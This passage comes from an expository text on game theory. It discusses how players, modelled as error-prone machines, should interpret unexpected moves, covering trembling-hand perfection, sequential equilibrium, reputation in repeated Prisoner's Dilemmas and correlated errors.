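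The two possibilities can diverge even for machines that carry out the same strategy. Player I can implement "go down at both moves" with two states, one for each move, or with a single state that it uses for both. Suppose that the reason for the unexpected "across" is that one entry in the machine's output function has changed:

| Player I's machine | Output at the first move after the change | Output at the third move | Player II's best response |
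|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, one for each move | across | down | down, for 2 |
| One state for both moves | across | across | across, for 4 |

In the two-state machine, the fault affects only the state for the first move, but in the one-state machine the first and third moves depend on the same entry, so both go wrong. If each state lowers player I's payoff, player I has a reason to use the one-state machine, where a failure at the first move would carry over to the third. If instead the output function is intact and something interfered with a single action after the machine chose it, both machines play down at the third move. Player II therefore can't work out its best response from player I's strategy alone. It also needs to know how the machine is built and what kind of fault produced the move it just saw.

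## Explaining deviations as errors

To respond to an unexpected move, player II needs an account of how errors happen. The most common account in game theory assumes that each player has a small probability of making an unintended move at every turn, with very little explanation of why. Play therefore reaches every point of the game with positive probability, so a player who sees "across" in the centipede can use the ordinary rules of probability to work out what to believe. The modeller then examines what the equilibria converge to as the error probabilities shrink towards zero.

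### Selten's trembling hand

Reinhard Selten defined subgame perfect equilibrium in 1965, but called it "perfect equilibrium". In *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, Selten (1975) called that name premature because the definition left some difficulties at unreached points, and he proposed a stricter definition.

In the version that van Damme sets out, the player who moves at information set h suffers "momentary insanity" with a small probability ε_h. An unspecified psychological mechanism then picks the action, and it gives every available action c a positive probability σ_h(c). A player who intends to choose c with probability s_h(c) therefore actually chooses it with probability

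(1 − ε_h) s_h(c) + ε_h σ_h(c).

Errors at different information sets are independent, even if the same player moves at both. Players take these errors into account when they choose their intended action at each information set. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of games with these errors, as the error probability ε_h at every information set h goes to zero. It only has to be the limit for one such sequence of games. Selten proved that every finite game in which players never forget what they knew or did has at least one trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, and that all such equilibria are subgame perfect.

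In Osborne's entry game, suppose the challenger intends to stay out but enters by mistake with probability ε. The incumbent gets 2(1 − ε) if it plans to fight and 2(1 − ε) + ε if it plans to acquiesce. Acquiescing is better by ε, so the incumbent never intends to fight, however small ε is. If the incumbent fights by mistake with probability η, the challenger gets 2(1 − η) by entering and 1 by staying out, so it enters as long as η is below 1/2. This leaves (in, acquiesce) as the only perfect equilibrium. The incumbent's empty threat to fight can be part of a Nash equilibrium only because the incumbent loses nothing by it when ε is zero.

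### Beliefs as limits of trembles

David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed in 1982 to write the players' beliefs into the equilibrium itself. Their sequential equilibrium is a pair (s, μ), where s is a combination of strategies and μ_h(x) is the probability that the player moving at information set h assigns to being at point x. It must satisfy two conditions:

- *Sequential rationality.* At every information set h, reached or not, the player i who moves there cannot gain by switching to another strategy r: u_i(s | h, μ) ≥ u_i(r, s_−i | h, μ).
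- *Consistency.* Some sequence of strategy combinations s¹, s², … converges to s, each gives every action a positive probability, and μ_h(x) is the limit of the probability of x given h under s^k.

In the entry game, the incumbent's information set contains a single point, so the incumbent assigns that point probability 1. Its payoff is 1 from acquiescing and 0 from fighting, so its threat to fight is again not credible.

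Beliefs do some work in a game adapted from van Damme. Player I stops, or chooses t or b. If it does not stop, player II chooses l or r without seeing which of the two player I chose:

| | Player II: l | Player II: r |
|---|---|---|
| Player I: stop | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Player I: t | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Player I: b | 0, 1 | 0, 4 |

Player II can keep player I from choosing t by planning to play r. Subgame perfection does not rule out this threat, because no separate subgame starts at player II's move. If player II does have to move and assigns probability μ to t, it gets 1 from l and 4(1 − μ) from r, so r is optimal if μ is below 3/4. Trembles that make t and b equally likely give μ = 1/2, so (stop, r) is a sequential equilibrium. If the 4 in the table were 1/2, r would be worse than l under every belief.

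Every perfect equilibrium is sequential, but some sequential equilibria are not perfect. Suppose two players choose simultaneously between *a* and *b*, and each gets 1 if both choose *a* and 0 otherwise. Both choosing *b* is a sequential equilibrium, since neither player can gain by switching alone, but it is not perfect, because the slightest chance that the other player chooses *a* by mistake makes *a* the better choice. Van Damme describes the difference as marginal, since the two concepts agree in almost all games.

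Neither concept answers Binmore's objection. In a sequential equilibrium, a surprised player may revise its beliefs about what has already happened, but it still expects everyone to follow s from then on. Each information set in the centipede has only one point, so player II has nothing to revise and still assigns zero probability to a second "across", whatever player I has just done. Kreps and Wilson suggested that a surprised player forms a new hypothesis about the strategies in use and derives its beliefs from that. Van Damme asks why such a player would not choose a best response to the new hypothesis instead of to s.

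### Errors in single moves and errors in whole strategies

The threat in the table depends on player I making one choice among three options. Suppose instead that player I first decides whether to stop and, if not, chooses between t and b. Player II still does not see that second choice.

If trembles affect single moves, a mistaken decision not to stop is no evidence about player I's next move. Player I will still intend to play t, which gives it more than b whatever player II does, so μ is close to 1. Player II therefore plays l, and player I has no reason to stop. If trembles affect whole strategies, player I may choose "don't stop, then b" by mistake more often than "don't stop, then t". Then μ can take any value and the threat survives, although it is not even subgame perfect in the two-step version of the game.

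The same distinction determines what player II should do in the three-move centipede. With trembles on single moves, the probability q that player I goes across at the third move too is the chance of a slip there, and player II goes down as long as q is below 1/3. With trembles on whole strategies, player I can mistakenly adopt either "across, then down" or "across twice". If these mistakes are equally likely, q is 1/2 and player II should go across. If "across, then down" is exactly twice as likely, q is 1/3, so player II is indifferent and may go across with probability 1/3. The equilibrium that Binmore defended therefore passes Selten's test when the errors are in whole strategies. More generally, according to Asheim (2022), *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, trembles on whole strategies yield backward induction in games of perfect information where each player moves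 only once, but not necessarily in others.

Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) restores backward induction here by ranking the errors. If one strategy gives a player less than another, the player must choose the worse one at most ε times as often as the better one. Going across twice gives player I less than going across and then down, so q goes to zero as ε does. Myerson justifies the ranking by arguing that players take more care to avoid mistakes that lead to larger losses. That may hold for a program tested most heavily where failure would do the most harm, but a memory cell is no less likely to become corrupted when the resulting harm would be greater.

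When trembles occur on single moves, a player has to treat its later self as someone else who may slip, which can lead it to choose a weakly dominated strategy. In Van Damme's example, player I can hand a simple task to player II or do it itself at a later move, and gets 1 if whoever does it makes no mistake. If player I expects to slip 2% of the time and player II 1% of the time, it should delegate, for an expected payoff of 0.99 instead of 0.98. Yet "do it myself, without a mistake" is a strategy that guarantees 1, so delegating is weakly dominated, meaning that it is never better and sometimes worse. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, also note that Selten's concept doesn't exclude dominated strategies in games with successive moves.

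Van Damme's remedy, quasi-perfect equilibrium, has players allow for others' future errors but not their own. Pimienta and Shen show in *On the Equivalence between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* that this difference rarely matters, because perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibrium are the same in generic games, those without special coincidences among the payoffs. When it does matter, Selten's perfect equilibrium seems better for machines, because a machine with a known failure rate has good reason to delegate to a more reliable one.

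### Slips, faulty reasoning and confused histories

A tremble in Selten's sense is a mistake in carrying out a decision the player has already made. Ben-Porath (1992), in *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backward Induction in Perfect Information Games*, separates such mistakes from mistakes in reasoning. He first assumes only common certainty of rationality at the start of the game, which is like common knowledge except that later moves can overturn it. In a four-move centipede, this assumption excludes only the last two outcomes.

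Backward induction fails there because player II can explain an opening "across" in several ways. Player I may be choosing at random, it may think that player II chooses at random, or it may be perfectly rational and expect player II to conclude that player I chooses at random. In the three-move game, q is 1/2 under the first explanation, so going across is worth 2.5 to player II and going down is worth only 2.

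Ben-Porath then adds common certainty that at every point there is a small probability of a mistake in implementation. The players now choose their backward-induction strategies, because a player who sees an unexpected move attributes it to a mistake and still believes that everyone is rational. He reports that he could find no attractive set of assumptions that gives this result for players who make no mistakes, so his argument for backward induction relies on the possibility of mistakes and not on common certainty of rationality alone.

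Mistakes in reasoning can have the opposite effect. In *Backward induction with players who doubt others' faultlessness* (2005), a player analysing a future decision assigns a small probability to others reaching a different conclusion from the same analysis. In a long centipede game, this doubt is enough to overturn the prediction that players do not cooperate. The result doesn't require anyone to build a reputation or read intentions into earlier moves.

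A simple calculation shows one way in which small doubts can add up. Suppose that, as at the second move of the three-move game, going across is worthwhile if the next player will do so with probability above 1/3. A player reasons back from the end, one move at a time. If it concludes that the next player would go down, it should conclude "down" for the current move, and if "across", then "across". But at each step it has a 1% chance of drawing the wrong conclusion. Errors carry over to all the earlier moves unless another error cancels them, so after n steps the probability of concluding "across" is

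½ [1 − (1 − 0.02)^n].

The probability that this player goes across next passes 1/3 at 55 steps of reasoning. An opponent who knows how the player reasons should then go across too. If the player reasoned perfectly but had a 1% chance of slipping at each move, that probability would be 1%, however long the game.

*Extensive Games of Imperfect Recall and Mind Perfection* (Ayres, 1998) proposes a third kind of error, in which a player mistakes one situation for another. Two histories are "similar" if the same player moves after both and has the same actions available. In a "trembling mind perfect" equilibrium, each player's strategy must be a best response to the others' strategies, and must remain one in some version of the game where the player occasionally mistakes the actual history for a similar one. Every game with perfect recall has such an equilibrium. A "mind perfect" equilibrium,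 which is a stronger concept, must be subgame perfect and have players take the same action at all similar histories. Some games have no mind perfect equilibrium.

Ayres gives an example with the same order of moves as the three-move centipede. Both players get 0 if either exits at the first or second move, and 1 if play reaches the third, whatever player I does there. At the third move, exiting and continuing are equally good for a player that knows where it is. But a player that might apply its third-move instruction at the first move should always continue, because exiting at the first move would give it 0 instead of 1. Selten's trembles allow either instruction at the third move.

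This kind of confusion does not explain the deviation in the centipede itself. Player I's program plays "down" at both its moves, so a machine that confuses the two still plays down. Player II never moves, and Binmore's equilibrium passes the test. Ayres acknowledges that the concept removes only some weakly dominated strategies, and that much depends on which situations the modeller counts as similar.

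### Punishing a slip

Errors can also make a player unwilling to carry out a threat. Suppose two players use grim machines, which punish a single defection forever, and each machine reads only the other's moves. Player II's machine defects once by mistake, but it will cooperate in the next round because it has no record of its own move.

If player I punishes, it gets 4 in the next round. Player II's machine then sees a defection and defects from then on, so player I gets 1 in every later round. Counted from the next round, punishing yields 4 + δ/(1 − δ), while ignoring the slip yields 3/(1 − δ). Ignoring it is better if

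3/(1 − δ) > 4 + δ/(1 − δ), that is, if δ > 1/3.

With δ at 0.9, player I gets 13 by punishing and 30 by ignoring the slip.

The same inequality determines whether grim deters deliberate defection, because player II's machine has not registered its own error. If player I punishes the error, it is in the same position as a player who defects first. A threat strong enough to deter player I from defecting first therefore also deters it from punishing. The argument applies to any pair of identical machines that read only the opponent's moves and cooperate in equilibrium. But if player I ignores defections, player II can defect on purpose.

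The threat becomes credible again if the machines also take their own moves as input. After its slip, player II's machine then defects during the punishment too. With δ = 0.9, player I gets 10 by defecting from the next round on and 9 by cooperating for one more round first. So whether the punishment is optimal depends on an input that makes no difference unless a machine errs.

Even a credible grim strategy performs badly when players make repeated errors. If each player slips in 1% of rounds, the first slip comes after about 50 rounds on average, and cooperation never returns. Rubinstein's threat-displaying machine restores cooperation quickly. If player II's machine slips during the cooperative phase, player I defects in the next round, both defect in the following round, and then both cooperate again. Punishing is still not optimal for player I if δ is above 1/2, for the reason just given,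 but a slip interrupts cooperation for only a few rounds.

### What survives among error-prone automata

Rubinstein's machine defects first, then follows the rule known as Pavlov or "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats the last action if the opponent cooperated and changes it otherwise. *Asymptotic behavior of strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Ioannou, 2014) includes this rule among its three strategies and distinguishes between errors in carrying out an action, in perceiving one's own action, and in perceiving the opponent's.

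Ioannou (2013), in *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors*, calculates that at any positive error rate, two tit-for-tat machines spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes. With the payoffs used here, errors lower their average payoff from 3 to 2. Making errors ever rarer therefore does not recover the result for error-free machines, at least when players care only about long-run averages. Ioannou also recounts a 1991 tournament with random shocks in which tit for tat came eighth out of thirteen. The winner was a more forgiving strategy that kept cooperating as long as the opponent cooperated often enough.

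Ioannou's main experiment uses a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, to develop the automata. The automata play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against one another and against copies of themselves. They sometimes perform the wrong action or misread the opponent's. Their designers then revise them based on all the scores.

As errors became more likely, the surviving machines used fewer states, reciprocated cooperation less and tolerated fewer defections. Above a certain error rate, the population converged on permanent defection. Below it, various machines that responded to past moves survived, and none was clearly best. Misreading the opponent did more damage than performing the wrong action.

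In the machine game, errors seemed to preserve threats, because a punishing state that is sometimes useful is worth the added complexity. Among Ioannou's machines, however, selection removed conditional behaviour altogether when there was enough noise. How far this generalises is uncertain. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that each Nash equilibrium of the repeated game can be destabilised by some sequence of mutants, so populations with an unlimited range of strategies keep moving between more and less cooperative equilibria. The machines that prevail in a simulation may therefore be replaced later.

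### Trembles that make early moves into messages

All these models choose errors for their simplicity. Anderlini and Sabourian (1995), in *Cooperation and Effective Computability*, instead require the errors themselves to be something that a Turing machine could calculate, and obtain a much stronger conclusion. They study common-interest games, in which one combination of payoffs is better for every player than any other. An example is this game from a later paper by Robert Evans and Jonathan Thomas (with the actions relabelled):

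| | Player II: a | Player II: b | Player II: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player I: a | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player I: b | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Player I: c | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the players repeat this game forever, they can get stuck with a payoff of 2 each. Each plays *b* and switches permanently to *c* if the other does anything else. A player who plays *a* to suggest something better only sets off the punishment.

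Anderlini and Sabourian (1997), in *Cooperation and Computability in N-Player Games*, extended the original two-player theorem to any finite number of players. Its assumptions are as follows:

- Players care about their long-run average payoff and don't discount the future.
- Each player chooses a Turing machine that either produces an action after every possible history or never produces one. Machines that never produce an action are dominated, and any working machine is a best response to them.
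- With probability ε, a player's choice gives way to a machine drawn at random from a fixed distribution, its tremble. The trembles of different players are independent.
- A Turing machine can compute the probability of each machine in the tremble. It can also approximate, as closely as desired, the total probability of machines that are not "quasi-cooperative". A quasi-cooperative machine is one that, having once played its part of the efficient outcome, plays it for ever.

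By the theorem, there is a set of machines R_i for each player i with the following property. If each player i's tremble gives positive probability to every machine in R_i, then in the limit as ε goes to zero, every equilibrium gives all players their efficient payoffs, which are 3 each in the game above. The theorem also guarantees that such equilibria exist.

The proof constructs a machine that uses its early moves as a message. Suppose player I wants to convince player II that it will play a for ever:

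1. The machine lists the machines in player I's tremble that are not quasi-cooperative. It stops when those left over have a small total probability compared with its own.
2. It opens with a move that player I's equilibrium machine would not make.
3. In each round after that, it simulates the next machine on the list, finds out what that machine would do after the history so far, and does something else. Until it has finished the list it also avoids a, which is always possible with three actions.
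4. It then plays a for ever.

Suppose the signalling machine has a probability of 0.001 in the tremble, and the machines it leaves off the list have a total probability of 0.00001. By the time the signalling machine plays a, player II has seen it act differently from every listed machine. The odds are then at least 100 to 1 that it will go on playing a, so player II does best to play a too. Players care only about long-run averages, so signalling doesn't reduce player I's payoff. Player I could therefore get close to 3 by using this machine, and its equilibrium machine must do at least as well. Because this is a common-interest game, player II must then get close to 3 too.

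Without trembles, the signalling moves would lie off the equilibrium path, and player II could interpret them in any way. *Communication, Computability and Common Interest Games* (Anderlini, 1995) explains why ordinary trembles don't solve this in a game played once after an exchange of messages. Players who choose by mistake might be so likely to take the inferior action after every message that no message would be encouraging. The theorem therefore needs trembles under which some message is always encouraging.

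Computability makes this possible in several ways. There are countably many Turing machines, so a finite list can cover all but a tiny share of the probability. One machine can also simulate another. The signalling machine must compute its own probability to set the length of the list, but that probability depends on its own program. A theorem about self-reference, related to the trick behind Rubinstein's self-recognising program, removes this circularity. If the trembles were not computable, no machine could determine when to stop listing. The set R_i is large because it must contain a suitable signaller for every admissible tremble, but each signaller's probability can be arbitrarily small.

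With more than two players, all but the last take turns to signal. The last player cooperates once everyone else has signalled. The player before it can foresee this and therefore has a reason to signal, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier player. Anderlini and Sabourian show that the argument fails with infinitely many players, since only finitely many can have signalled after any finite number of rounds. It can also fail if the trembles are correlated. For example, if trembles almost always make exactly one of three players cooperative, player II's signal is evidence that player I's was misleading.

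They don't claim that anyone could choose these machines deliberately, because finding the optimal Turing machine may be uncomputable. They prefer to read the equilibria as resting points of learning or evolution, but in this paper they assume that such a process reaches them without modelling it.

### Machines that punish anyone who listens

Evans and Thomas (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment*, argue that the result does not come from computability. For any cooperative machine X that player I might use by mistake, they add an "alter ego" that behaves exactly like X as long as player II keeps to its inefficient equilibrium strategy, and punishes player II for ever if it departs. If the alter ego is 99 times as likely as X, player II will think that it probably faces the alter ego, however player I signals. In the game above, departing from b would then give player II a payoff of at most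 about 0.03 on average, so it ignores the signal and both players continue to get 2.

A Turing machine can carry out the alter ego's strategy, and the new tremble is as computable as the old one. With a few changes, it also satisfies the condition on quasi-cooperative machines. But the requirement that every machine either always or never produce an action excludes it. If X never produces an action, its alter ego produces none while player II keeps to its strategy, but produces one if player II deviates. Evans and Thomas see no reason to let a player consider X possible but not a slightly modified X.

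Evans and Thomas are right that the theorem depends on which faulty programs the modeller admits. But their own tremble is a peculiar description of errors, because nearly all the faulty programs in it defend the inefficient equilibrium that the players are in. Evans and Thomas do not say that players must hold such beliefs, only that a theory meant to work for all sufficiently rich trembles should not rule those beliefs out.

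They also show what kind of error would guarantee cooperation. They call a set of strategies "draconian" if its members are prepared to punish some opponents as harshly as possible all the time, or arbitrarily close to all the time. If the strategies that a tremble must include are not draconian, some tremble that includes them supports almost any payoffs above certain minimum levels. Including a single draconian strategy is enough to exclude the inefficient payoffs, at least in games where randomising does not make the harshest punishment any harsher. This strategy starts by cooperating. If the opponent fails to cooperate in round t, the strategy punishes until the opponent's average payoff is below 1/t, then offers to cooperate again.

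An opponent who never settles into cooperating with this strategy gets an average of zero against it. The opponent does better to try cooperating, even if it thinks this is unlikely to work, so player I can secure nearly its efficient payoff by imitating the strategy. Player I does not need to send a message persuading the opponent that it is well disposed. The construction relies on punishments that grow without limit, which would lower payoffs if the players were not infinitely patient. Evans and Thomas leave open whether any version of it works when both players discount the future at the same rate.

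## Which errors and beliefs are correlated

An account of errors has to state how likely each error is and which errors occur together. In the centipede game, Player II often can't tell whether Player I's error was an independent slip, as in Selten's model, or came from a faulty program that will err again. Player II's best response then depends on how common each kind of error is.

### Slips and faulty programs in one game

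The following calculation, which is not from the literature, uses only the payoffs of the three-move centipede and Bayes' rule. Suppose that player I's program is faulty with probability φ, and that a faulty program goes across at both its moves. A correct program chooses the best action for player I, but at each move it independently slips to the other action with probability s. Player II knows φ and s but can't read the program.

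As before, player II should answer "across" with "across" if q, the probability that player I will go across again, is above 1/3. Suppose that a correct program aims to go down at both moves. Ignoring the tiny chance that it slips twice, q is the probability that the program is faulty, given that it has just gone across:

q = φ / [φ + (1 − φ)s].

This is below 1/3, and player II goes down, if

s > 2φ/(1 − φ).

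If one program in a thousand is faulty, the probability of a slip has to exceed about 0.2%:

| Probability of a slip | Probability that the program is faulty, after "across" | Player II's average from going across | Player II's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 1.27 | down |
| 0.1% | 50% | 2.50 | across |
| 0.01% | 91% | 3.73 | across |

Backward induction therefore holds only if slips are at least about twice as common as faulty programs. If correct programs slip less often, it is less likely to hold, because an "across" is then stronger evidence of a faulty program.

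When slips are rarer than that, player II can't go across every time, because a correct player I would then go across on purpose to collect 3. "Across" would no longer be a sign of a fault, and player II would do better to go down. If φ is below 1/3, both players randomise in the only equilibrium. A correct player I goes across with probability 2φ/(1 − φ), slips included, which keeps q at 1/3 and makes player II indifferent. Player II goes across with probability 1/3, which makes a correct player I indifferent. With φ at 0.001, player I goes across in about 0.3% of games, and a faulty program accounts for a third of these cases.

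If both kinds of error become ever rarer but s stays above twice φ, player II plans to go down, as backward induction requires. If s instead stays below twice φ, player II plans to go across with probability 1/3, however small s and φ become. Player I almost always goes down at once in either case, so someone who only watched the games would have great difficulty telling the two cases apart.

The result also depends on how many of the faulty programs go across a second time. If only half do, player II goes down unless s is below about half of φ. If fewer than a third do, player II always goes down.

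### Binmore's equilibrium as a limit

Binmore defended the second of these limits as the interesting equilibrium for the questions the centipede was built to explore, rather than the backward-induction one. He also denied that perfect common knowledge of rationality must differ sharply from a situation that falls slightly short of it.

The calculation supports him if slips are rare enough. Suppose there are no slips, and a modeller adds a one-in-a-million chance of a faulty program. If the modeller began with the backward-induction plan, player II's probability of going across jumps from 0 to 1/3. If the modeller began with Binmore's equilibrium, that probability stays at 1/3 and player I's changes by only a few millionths. But if slips are more than twice as common as faulty programs, the backward-induction plan is the one that changes smoothly.

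The prediction depends on the ratio of two vanishing probabilities. For a machine, someone could estimate this ratio by running many copies and counting how often a wrong output recurs. For people, nobody can observe it, so it is fair to worry about a prediction that depends on it. The ratio can't be worked out from the payoffs and the order of moves, which fits Binmore's complaint that formal models leave out the context on which counterfactuals depend.

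### A small doubt in a long game

In the three-move centipede, the possibility of a fault doesn't help a correct player I, whose average payoff is still 1, ignoring slips. In a long game it can help a great deal. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) considers two players who repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma a known number of times. By backward induction, both defect in every round. But suppose player II assigns a small probability φ to player I being able to play only tit for tat.

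To see what this does, measure payoffs relative to the 1 per round that each player gets from mutual defection. Mutual cooperation then brings 2, defecting alone brings 3, and cooperating alone costs 1. With n rounds left, the argument goes as follows:

1. If player I ever does something that tit for tat would not do, it reveals that it is an ordinary player. Both then defect until the end and gain nothing more.
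2. Player II can cooperate until player I defects, and defect from then on. This brings 2n against tit for tat and costs at most 1 otherwise, so player II can count on an average of at least 2φn − 1. If player II has just defected, it has to accept one round of retaliation first, so it can count on only 2φ(n − 1) − 2.
3. An ordinary player I who imitates tit for tat can finish at most 4 behind player II, the difference between defecting alone and cooperating alone. It can therefore count on at least 2φ(n − 1) − 6.
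4. If player I defects when tit for tat would cooperate, it gets at most 3 and then nothing. If it cooperates, it loses at most 1 now and can count on 2φ(n − 2) − 6 from the rounds that remain. Cooperating is better if n > 5/φ + 2.

With φ at 1%, an ordinary player I imitates tit for tat while more than 502 rounds remain. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anybody defects has an upper limit that depends on φ but not on the length of the game. If we exclude equilibria that another equilibrium would improve on, nobody defects until about 500 rounds from the end. In a game of 10,000 rounds, that means both players cooperate in at least 95% of rounds. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is loose. If φ were 1, players would defect only in the last round, but the formula would allow defections in the last eight.

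Player II need not believe that player I might be able to play only tit for tat. Suppose player II knows that player I is an ordinary player, but player I is not sure that player II knows this. Player I then imitates tit for tat in the hope of deceiving player II, who pretends to be deceived because doing so gives a higher payoff. The same happens at higher levels of uncertainty, as long as it is not common knowledge that player I is an ordinary player.

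The kind of fault matters more than its probability. Kreps and colleagues also consider a player who enjoys mutual cooperation, and so prefers to cooperate in any round in which the other does. If only one player might have this taste, both defect throughout. The other player is certain to defect in the last round, so even a player with the taste would defect then, and backward induction extends this to every earlier round. If both players might have the taste, long cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is defection. A fault that links the rounds, such as playing tit for tat, guarantees cooperation, but a fault that only changes the payoffs within each round does not.

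A critic could object that a theorist can get any desired result by choosing a suitable fault, and the objection has some force. In 1986, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin used other forms of "craziness" to prove a folk theorem for long finite games, which allows a wide range of outcomes. Tit for tat is a reasonable fault to worry about because it is a simple program that someone might plausibly write, and it won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournament. But that doesn't justify assigning no probability to other faults.

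### Which equilibria survive small doubts

Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, consider an analyst who wants to reject some Nash equilibria as unreasonable. The analyst knows who moves when and what each player observes, but is slightly unsure of the payoffs. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine think the analyst should hesitate to reject an equilibrium if a game almost identical to the analyst's model has an almost identical equilibrium in which every player has a strictly best strategy.

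Their faulty players have unusual payoffs rather than unusual programs, but the difference is small. A "crazy" player's payoffs make one strategy the best at every opportunity, so the player carries it out as a program would. They keep the game fixed while the doubts shrink, which the 1982 model does not do. Cooperation in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma therefore disappears as φ goes to zero, although for any fixed φ it prevails if the game is long enough.

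Their results depend on what an unexpected move might reveal:

| What players may be unsure of | What an unexpected move can reveal | Equilibria (without randomisation) that survive |
|---|---|---|
| All payoffs, including their own | that another player should change its plan | every Nash equilibrium |
| Other players' payoffs, with independent oddities | that the same player will probably deviate again | roughly, those that pass Selten's test with errors in whole strategies |
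| Other players' payoffs, with correlated oddities | that a third player will probably deviate too | roughly, those that pass it when different players' errors may also be correlated |

Osborne's entry game illustrates the first row. Suppose there is a tiny chance of an unusual case in which fighting is the incumbent's better reply and the challenger gains from entering even if fought. Only the challenger knows whether this case holds. It enters only if it does, because otherwise it expects to be fought and stays out. An incumbent who sees it enter therefore concludes that fighting is better. The empty threat still deters entry in the ordinary case, but only because the challenger knows more about the incumbent's payoffs than the incumbent does. An incumbent who knew its own payoffs would acquiesce as before.

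The second row covers errors like those in the centipede calculation, where one player's mistakes are correlated across its moves. Fudenberg and colleagues note that Selten introduced separate errors for each move to exclude this kind of correlation. A modeller who uses his concept therefore assumes that errors are independent slips.

If an analyst follows this advice, little remains of the stricter equilibrium concepts. Dekel and Gul report that the analyst can still exclude some strategies without assuming equilibrium, by deleting weakly dominated strategies once and then strictly dominated strategies as many times as necessary. In the three-move centipede, this rules out only player I's strategy of going across twice.

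Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, defend backward induction against this kind of scepticism. They concede that a deviation might show that a player is irrational. But if rational players could reasonably continue in a way that made the deviation unprofitable, that confirms that a rational player would not deviate, and it hardly matters what would actually happen afterwards. Their argument requires players to be so sure of one another's rationality that they stop believing in it only when the evidence is compelling. In the centipede, a single "across" may be compelling enough, because it raises the probability of a faulty program to 91% when φ is 0.1% and the probability of a slip is 0.01%.

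A much harder test requires an equilibrium to survive every kind of small doubt instead of just one. Kajii and Morris (1995) study this requirement in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*. It excludes even some equilibria in which each player would lose by switching. An analyst who knows only that errors are rare, not which kinds occur together, therefore can't reject many equilibria or safely recommend many.

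### Errors that two players share

Different players' errors can also be correlated, for instance because two machines run code from the same supplier. This affects a third player who has to respond to both. Here is a simplified version of an example from Fudenberg and colleagues, with payoffs chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Players I and II are each about to show heads or tails. Player III gets to move only if something has gone wrong, and it has three options:

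- opt out, for −0.5;
- choose A, which gives 1 unless both players show heads, when it gives −3;
- choose B, which gives 1 unless both show tails, when it gives −3.

If the machines' errors are independent and each machine shows heads half the time, A and B both average 0, so player III should not opt out. As long as the machines are independent, at least one of A and B averages 0 or more, whatever the two probabilities of heads are. But if the same fault makes both show heads or both show tails, with equal probability, A and B each average −1 and player III should opt out, even though each machine still shows heads half the time. Player I may then avoid the move that brings player III into the game, because it expects player III to opt out.

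Hillas and Kohlberg recount a disagreement among game theorists about whether a player may reasonably hold correlated beliefs about two other players when nothing in the game connects them. Aumann saw no reason to exclude such beliefs, since two players who went to the same school might have similar dispositions. B. Douglas Bernheim objected that, in a purely strategic situation, the features of the game are the only relevant information. He thought that a school could make a difference only by teaching something else of substance, and that a theory of rationality should not depend on an unexplained "something else".

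Their reply to Bernheim doesn't assume a school. Suppose players I and II choose separately, without any information about each other, and player III wonders whether each will play safe. Player III doesn't know how cautious rational players tend to be. It thinks the share who play safe is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, so it gives each player a 50% chance of playing safe. If it learns that player I played safe, its estimate for player II rises to 82%, because player I's choice is evidence about rational players in general. It should therefore assign a probability of 41% to both playing safe, rather than 25%.

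Stalnaker distinguishes causal from evidential independence. The rules of a game ensure that players' choices are *causally* independent, which means that if player I had chosen differently, player II would still have done the same. The choices may still be *evidentially* dependent, so that an observer, player III, could learn something about one from the other. To work out what player I could cause, we vary its choice and hold player II's fixed. Player III should instead update its beliefs on player I's choice, while holding fixed its evidence about players in general. Stalnaker thinks a general ban on correlated beliefs could only come from confusing these two kinds of independence.

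Bernheim's objection is even weaker when the players are machines, because their "school" may be a shared piece of code that anyone can identify. The objection does raise a problem, though, because a modeller who allows correlated beliefs may also have to change the equilibrium concept. Hillas and Kohlberg themselves say that independence seems essential to the spirit of Nash equilibrium.

A model can correlate players' plans without correlating their errors. In a correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1974, a mediator randomly draws a combination of actions and privately recommends to each player its own action, and no player gains by disobeying. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, a mediator could toss a coin to choose between the two outcomes on which the players coordinate. Marchesi and Gatti (2020), in *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games*,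 add errors to this idea for games with successive moves. Players may fail to follow a recommendation, but they do so independently at every information set. The recommendations correlate the players' intended moves, but a mistake is no evidence about later mistakes by the same player or any other. Their concept improves behaviour off the equilibrium path in the same way as Selten's, and it has the same limitation when errors come from faulty programs.

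### Two copies of one program

Suppose two machines running exact copies of the same program play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They receive the same input, and neither can read the other's code. In normal operation their actions match, but only because the programs are copies, whereas in the program game a player cooperates because it has checked the other's code.

If correlation is all that matters, a player should cooperate when its action is good enough evidence about the other's. Let r be the probability that the actions match, whichever action the player takes. Cooperating then earns 3r on average, and defecting earns r + 4(1 − r), or 4 − 3r. Cooperating looks better if r is above 2/3, and exact copies have r close to 1. But if the player holds the other machine's action fixed, defecting earns 1 more, whatever r is.

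Dekel and Gul object to the symmetry argument because a player who departs from the theory's prediction can't assume that the other will depart too. The same objection applies to Newcomb's problem. Box A contains $1,000, and box B contains either $1 million or nothing. A person may take both boxes or only B. A genie has already predicted the person's choice, and it put the million in B if it predicted that the person would take only B. Dekel and Gul would take both boxes, so they expect B to be empty. If they took only B, they would prove the genie wrong and get nothing. They think the paradox comes from insisting that the genie would still be right if the person departed from the predicted choice.

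This works less well for copies. The genie's accuracy is a hypothesis about its predictions, which a surprising choice could refute. Two copies match because of how someone made them, and a surprising output from one might be a sign of what is in both. What stays fixed depends on where the change occurs:

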